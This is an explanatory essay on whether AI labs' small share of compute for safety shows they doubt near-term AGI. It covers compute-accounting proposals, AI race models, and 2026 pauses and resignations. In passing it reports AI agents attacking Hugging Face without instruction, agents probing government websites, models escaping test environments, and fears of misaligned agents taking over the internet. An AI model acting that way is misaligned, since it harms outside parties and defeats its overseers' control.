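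Two proposals from November 2026 try to distinguish capabilities compute from safety compute so that labs can agree to limit the former. Under such a limit, labs would be tempted to relabel capabilities work as safety. One of them, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), therefore counts compute as capabilities compute if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even when it also improves safety. Under this rule, reinforcement learning from human feedback would count as capabilities compute.

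Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would also rather count some harmless work as capabilities than let work that speeds up AI escape the limit. They want a definition that experts can apply consistently and that still slows progress when companies adjust their activities to get around it. They note that counting everything a lab does as capabilities would meet those aims but leave labs no room to use their remaining compute for safety. So they exempt narrow safety work and narrow product development, while accepting that dropping one or both exemptions would make the rule easier to apply.

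These definitions are better suited to limiting the speed of AI development than to testing labs' sincerity. If a lab spent a lot of money making its agents both safer and more useful, none of it would count as safety spending. Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that use little compute as negligible. That makes sense for slowing AI down, but it would leave out a lot of safety research that may be important. A safety share calculated their way is therefore closer to a minimum than to a full account.

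Dean and Larsen give an example of what a lab might disclose. Capabilities R&D takes 64% of all compute, other R&D takes 4%, and classifiers, which are programs that watch for misuse by customers, take another 4%. Serving customers takes 19%, customer use that later feeds into training takes 2%, and 7% sits idle. If all the non-capabilities R&D is safety work, the safety share of R&D compute is 5.9%, almost exactly Anthropic's figure. If the lab also counts the misuse classifiers as safety R&D, the share nearly doubles to 11%, even though the lab uses its compute in the same way.

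To make such figures trustworthy, Dean and Larsen want each company to log every computing job, including who ran it, on which chips and with what data. AI systems and people would then sort the jobs into categories. The company would publish the results, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen non-capabilities projects, so that readers could judge whether they were classified correctly. An outside auditor would check the disclosure. It would at first be part of the safety framework that a lab publishes under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and would later move to a document with stiffer penalties for false statements, such as the company's financial reports.

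They admit that a determined cheat could evade this basic version by running capabilities work on someone else's computers or classifying it as something else. With further safeguards, they think auditors could keep the error to about 6%. That is small compared with a capabilities share of 64%, but if it means six percentage points, it is as large as the whole safety share that Anthropic reported. An audit good enough to enforce a slowdown might therefore still not distinguish a lab that spends 3% on safety from one that spends 9%.

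Counting a lab's published papers by topic is easier than estimating its spending, but a weaker measure. Labs have commercial reasons to keep their best capabilities research secret and to publish safety work, which helps their reputation and gives rivals less of an advantage. A lab could therefore publish mostly safety papers while using nearly all its compute for capabilities. A paper that took two people a month also counts the same as one that took a large team a year.

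## Could a lab that expects AGI soon still spend little on safety?

A lab could expect AGI within a few years and still spend little on safety. It might fear losing to a rival, or consider only the harm it would suffer itself. It might think the danger is fairly easy to manage, lack the people and ideas to use more money, or plan to spend later. Critics have a reply to each of these explanations, and outsiders could test each one by looking for what it predicts.

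### Competition

In a 2026 statement, about 1,337 employees of AI companies, including chief scientists and co-founders, wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reprints the statement in *Import AI 467*.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of a race to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its AI succeeds, 0 after any disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is the team's enmity towards rivals.

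Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. A team that cuts its safety level by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and beating a successful rival is worth s·e. The cut also adds a disaster risk of ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is 1/n of the time with n teams. These effects balance at

s = µ/(e·n)

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With µ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and face a 50% risk of disaster. Five teams face 80%. If two teams have half as much enmity, both choose full safety. Every team in this model knows that AI is coming and that carelessness causes disasters, so low safety alone cannot prove disbelief.

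A lab might even cut safety without any enmity, purely to avoid catastrophe. Suppose that two labs each have a 50% chance of building AGI first. Catastrophe follows with a 20% chance if our lab wins and a 30% chance if the rival wins, so the total risk is 25%. More safety spending would cut our lab's 20% to 15%, but would also slow it down. If its chance of winning falls to w, the total risk becomes

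15%·w + 30%·(1 − w) = 30% − 15%·w

The total risk is below 25% only if w stays above one third. A lab that expected its chance, w, to fall to 30% could sincerely refuse to spend more on safety, because the total risk would rise to 25.5%.

Critics question the rival's 30% risk. If the rival's risk is instead 20%, the same as our lab's at the start, the extra spending lowers the total risk however far our lab falls behind, as long as it keeps some chance of winning. The excuse therefore depends on believing that rivals are more dangerous. Two labs can sincerely believe this about each other, although at least one of them must be wrong.

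The slowdown may also be small. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models an 18-month "takeoff" from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under its assumptions, moving 5% of a lab's compute from capabilities work to safety delays the end of the takeoff by a little over half a month. That delay could decide a very close race, but it would rarely cut a lab's chance of winning from a half to below a third. Testing for dangerous abilities takes even fewer resources. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten) estimates that it might add 0.1% to the cost of training a major model.

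If competition is the real reason a lab spends little on safety, the lab should become more careful as its lead grows. In the version of the 2013 model where everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level rises in proportion to its lead over the second team. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar pattern in human players. Pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind led to unsafe choices. According to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Anthropic was winning the AI race by September 2026. But Anthropic's only published safety share covers eight days in July, so outsiders can't tell whether the share rose with the lead.

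A lab that spends little on safety because of competition should also welcome rules that bind every lab. The 1,337 employees asked the US government to help develop such rules. Even without them, the danger itself can encourage restraint. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment. In the model, greater danger favours going slowly over racing, though under some conditions both firms race forever. So the greater a lab says the danger is, the less convincingly it can blame competition for its low safety spending.

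### Harm that falls on other people

A lab that speeds up gets the full benefit of arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger it adds. Gan calls this the hazard externality. With three labs racing, the modelled takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If the labs follow a common rule chosen for their joint benefit, it lasts 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%. Even this rule doesn't account for the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone outside the labs.

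Shared harm explains only some of the haste in this model. At racing speed, another month of delay would reduce the labs' cumulative hazard by 8.3 percentage points, but impatience and shared harm together would justify forgoing a reduction of only 0.75 points. Gan attributes the rest to competition for commercial leadership. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei calling AI "such a glittering prize" that civilisation will struggle to restrain it at all.

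But Gan assumed that racing labs put half their compute into capabilities work and chose the strength of the contest to fit, rather than measuring it. He took the 75% risk from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. If the labs thought the risk was about 12%, impatience and shared harm would explain the same speed without any contest. The model is therefore consistent with both a lab that is desperate to win and one that thinks AI is much less dangerous than 75% implies, and in both cases the lab expects the takeoff to happen.

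Critics can reply that the labs' leaders would also die in an extinction, and that Anthropic and OpenAI say they work for humanity's benefit. This is a good objection to the labs' morals and to any claim that they weigh the harm fully, but it is little evidence of when they expect AGI.

Legal liability might show whether a lab spends little on safety out of selfishness or disbelief. If labs had to pay for large accidents, a selfish lab that believed they could happen would spend more to prevent them, while a lab that thought them impossible would have no reason to change. This test works only for disasters that courts and companies would survive.

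### A problem the lab thinks it can solve

According to Semafor's summary, Amodei argues in an essay that world-changing AI could be two years away and that disaster is plausible but not inevitable. Someone with this view might expect ordinary engineering to handle most of the danger. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic looks good to people who think safety mainly needs competent operations and a company that cares. He adds that the outlook is grim for everyone in the view of people who think the problem is much harder.

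Even if AI safety is a solvable problem, someone still has to solve it. A lab that warns the public about extinction can't defend a small safety budget by saying the risk is under control, unless it can point to the results behind that claim.

A lab that expects AGI soon but spends little on safety should be willing to change its mind. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, an AI startup, without being told to. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the incident had helped convince him that investing in risk prevention was not enough, and that labs must also slow the growth of capabilities. This is how someone who had thought the problem manageable should respond to bad news. An executive who thought AGI was far off would have had good reason to fix the security failure, but less reason to ask the whole industry to slow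 down.

### Too few people and ideas

Money does little for safety without people who can spend it well. People at AI labs told Astral Codex Ten that most of the cost of safety testing would be in complexity and personnel. Good ideas are scarce too. Clark describes an Anthropic project to automate research on supervising AI systems, in which the AI agents made much more progress after a human gave them good directions to pursue.

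Gan's other model, in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, makes a similar assumption, that half of what a lab learns about safety needs no dedicated compute and the rest has diminishing returns. In that model, doubling safety compute from 5% to 10% of the total speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

OpenAI's Superalignment team is the best evidence against this explanation. Its researchers wanted to run experiments, but managers refused them the compute. A lab can also reassign people quickly when it wants to. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability after its own models escaped test environments. The newspaper gives no source for the figure, and an engineer who keeps systems running can't necessarily invent new ways to control AI. But 150 people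 would equal two fifths of the safety staff Olson counted at four labs.

The main sign that a lab is choosing to spend little on safety is that it rejects safety researchers' requests for resources. A lab that lacks people and ideas will have open safety jobs at high salaries and will approve most good proposals. If safety researchers are waiting for chips, the shortage is the lab's own choice.

### Waiting until AI can do the research

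The last explanation is that safety money will buy much more later. Amodei writes that pausing in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous AI from such weak models. He compares studying them to studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". He argues that today's models are worth studying. OpenAI's 2023 plan went further by relying on AI systems to do most of the alignment research.

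The evidence on whether AI can do safety research was mixed in mid-2026. In an experiment Clark describes, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. The people who wrote the papers graded the results like conference submissions and rejected both, citing poor experiments and no new contribution. Yet an internal version of OpenAI's Astra model solved ten open problems in mathematics and computer science. Proofs are easy to check, though, unlike claims that a method will control a much smarter system.

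A lab that is waiting to spend more on safety should be starting to do so about now. Mowshowitz reproduces a criticism that Claude already "leads" 26% of AI development tasks at Anthropic. In one week in July, safety still accounted for about 6% of Anthropic's R&D compute. One week can't show a trend, but if the share stays there while AI takes over more of the research, the excuse that the lab is waiting will become hard to believe.

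Delaying safety spending also leaves little time for it to help. In Gan's 18-month takeoff, the second half of the capability growth and three quarters of the hazard occur in the same period of about three months.

The critics' best reply is that anyone can promise to spend later. The plan is believable only if outsiders can check it, for instance through a published schedule that raises the share spent on safety when AI reaches certain abilities. Anthropic has moved away from that kind of promise. According to the same list of criticisms, the third version of its safety policy dropped unilateral commitments to slow or stop if the company could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility. OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that labs should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning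 run, but it was still developing a framework for doing so.

### What moving compute could achieve

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* also estimates what a lab would gain by spending early. Gan starts with a lab that gives 50% of its compute to capabilities work, 5% to safety and 45% to customers, with total compute doubling every six months. At each moment, the danger is

[h(F) + k(F)·(speed of progress)]·exp(−S)

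Here F is the capability of the lab's best model, and S is the lab's stock of safety knowledge. The first term is the danger of having such a model in use, and the second is the danger of training a stronger one. Safety knowledge reduces both, and knowledge gained early protects the lab for longer. A regulator then looks for the division of compute that minimizes the total danger while limiting how much service customers lose and how late each new capability arrives.

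In the main case, customers give up the equivalent of about two months of average service. If the lab gives safety a constant 14.8% of its compute, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. If it starts by giving safety more than a third of its compute and gradually returns to 5%, the chance falls to 51%. If the initial risk is 25% instead, the same approach reduces it to 14%.

These results come from a model and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% from a judgment by the AI Futures Project and fitted the productivity of safety research to another of the project's judgments. Waiting might make sense if safety work becomes much more productive during the takeoff, but it would have to become more than about three times as productive before the best plan could shift safety work towards the end, relative to customer use.

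Gan mainly asks whether the compute for safety should come from customers or from capabilities research. The answer depends on how much of the lab's compute customers could use after the takeoff, when capabilities research no longer needs its share. If they could use more than 63.5%, the compute should come from customers, because slowing research would delay a large improvement in their service. Capabilities research should contribute too if customers could use less than that, or if the lab already uses most of its chips for research. Gan calculates from Anthropic's 2026 accounts that at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, so Anthropic would lose less by taking the compute from capabilities research.

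If the compute for safety comes from what the lab uses to serve customers, every capability in the model still arrives on its original date. A lab could then make itself much safer without falling behind in the race, which seriously weakens the excuse that competition keeps it from spending more on safety. The labs would answer that they need customers' money to buy the next generation of chips. The model leaves this out because it has no prices and the amount of compute grows regardless of what the lab does.

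### Pauses, pacing and resignations

Budgets are only one kind of evidence. Labs also reveal their beliefs when they delay products, stop training or let outsiders in.

OpenAI did the first two in 2026. In early August it said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, and it slowed the model's development, as its published safety framework required (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). On August 18 it announced a pause in frontier training and a shift of resources towards safety (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). It paused again in September and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026). Days later it delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because of its researchers' concerns, and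 a safety executive said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). Training was running again by October 23 (KSL, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*).

A lab that stops training its best models loses time to its competitors, so the pauses are good evidence that OpenAI thought those models were dangerous. They are weaker evidence that it expected AGI soon. Both pauses followed incidents in which agents had escaped their limits, and the second came as lawmakers were pressing the labs to slow down. A company whose agents were probing government websites would have reason to pause training regardless of its views on superintelligence. OpenAI did follow a rule it had set in advance when it slowed down Astra in August, which it did not clearly do with the 20% pledge.

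Amodei's call to pace the frontier bears more directly on timing. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of misaligned agents could take over the internet. But most of his plan depends on other companies and governments, and he says that pacing does not mean halting training. Karpf notes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei made the call. A slowdown that kept every company in its current position would benefit the leader, whether or not it believed AGI was near.

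Anthropic committed on its own to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. This costs little money but risks embarrassment, since the evaluators can report incidents and check whether the company keeps its promises. The commitment suggests that Anthropic takes the danger seriously and expects to withstand inspection. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports doubts about the independence of some evaluators, who share funders and close ties with the industry.

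Safety staff who resign give up more, but they reveal their own beliefs rather than their employer's. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that an Anthropic employee quit over safety days before Amodei published his essay. The resignation suggests the employee expected serious danger and thought the company was doing too little about it. The company's leaders may have expected the same danger but disagreed with the employee about what to do. Kokotajlo, who has given talks to current lab employees since leaving OpenAI, told Mills that the companies have a "continuous process of conflicted feelings" about whether they should stop.

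### Belief and truth

Even if critics proved that the labs' leaders never believed their own forecasts, AGI could still be close. Their opinions matter to a forecast only if the leaders know something outsiders don't, and much of the evidence about AI's abilities is public.

AI progressed quickly in the years after OpenAI's pledge. Someone who took the Superalignment team's small share of compute in 2023 and 2024 as a sign that insiders expected slow progress, and therefore predicted slow progress, would have been wrong. In June 2026 Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies, when four years earlier it could barely write one sensible line. Clark reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a piece of software in 14 hours, for $251, without seeing the original code. The test's designers think a person would need 2 to 17 weeks.

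Those gains don't prove that AGI is imminent, and a large safety budget in 2023 wouldn't have proved it either, because a lab can spend heavily to prepare for something that never happens.
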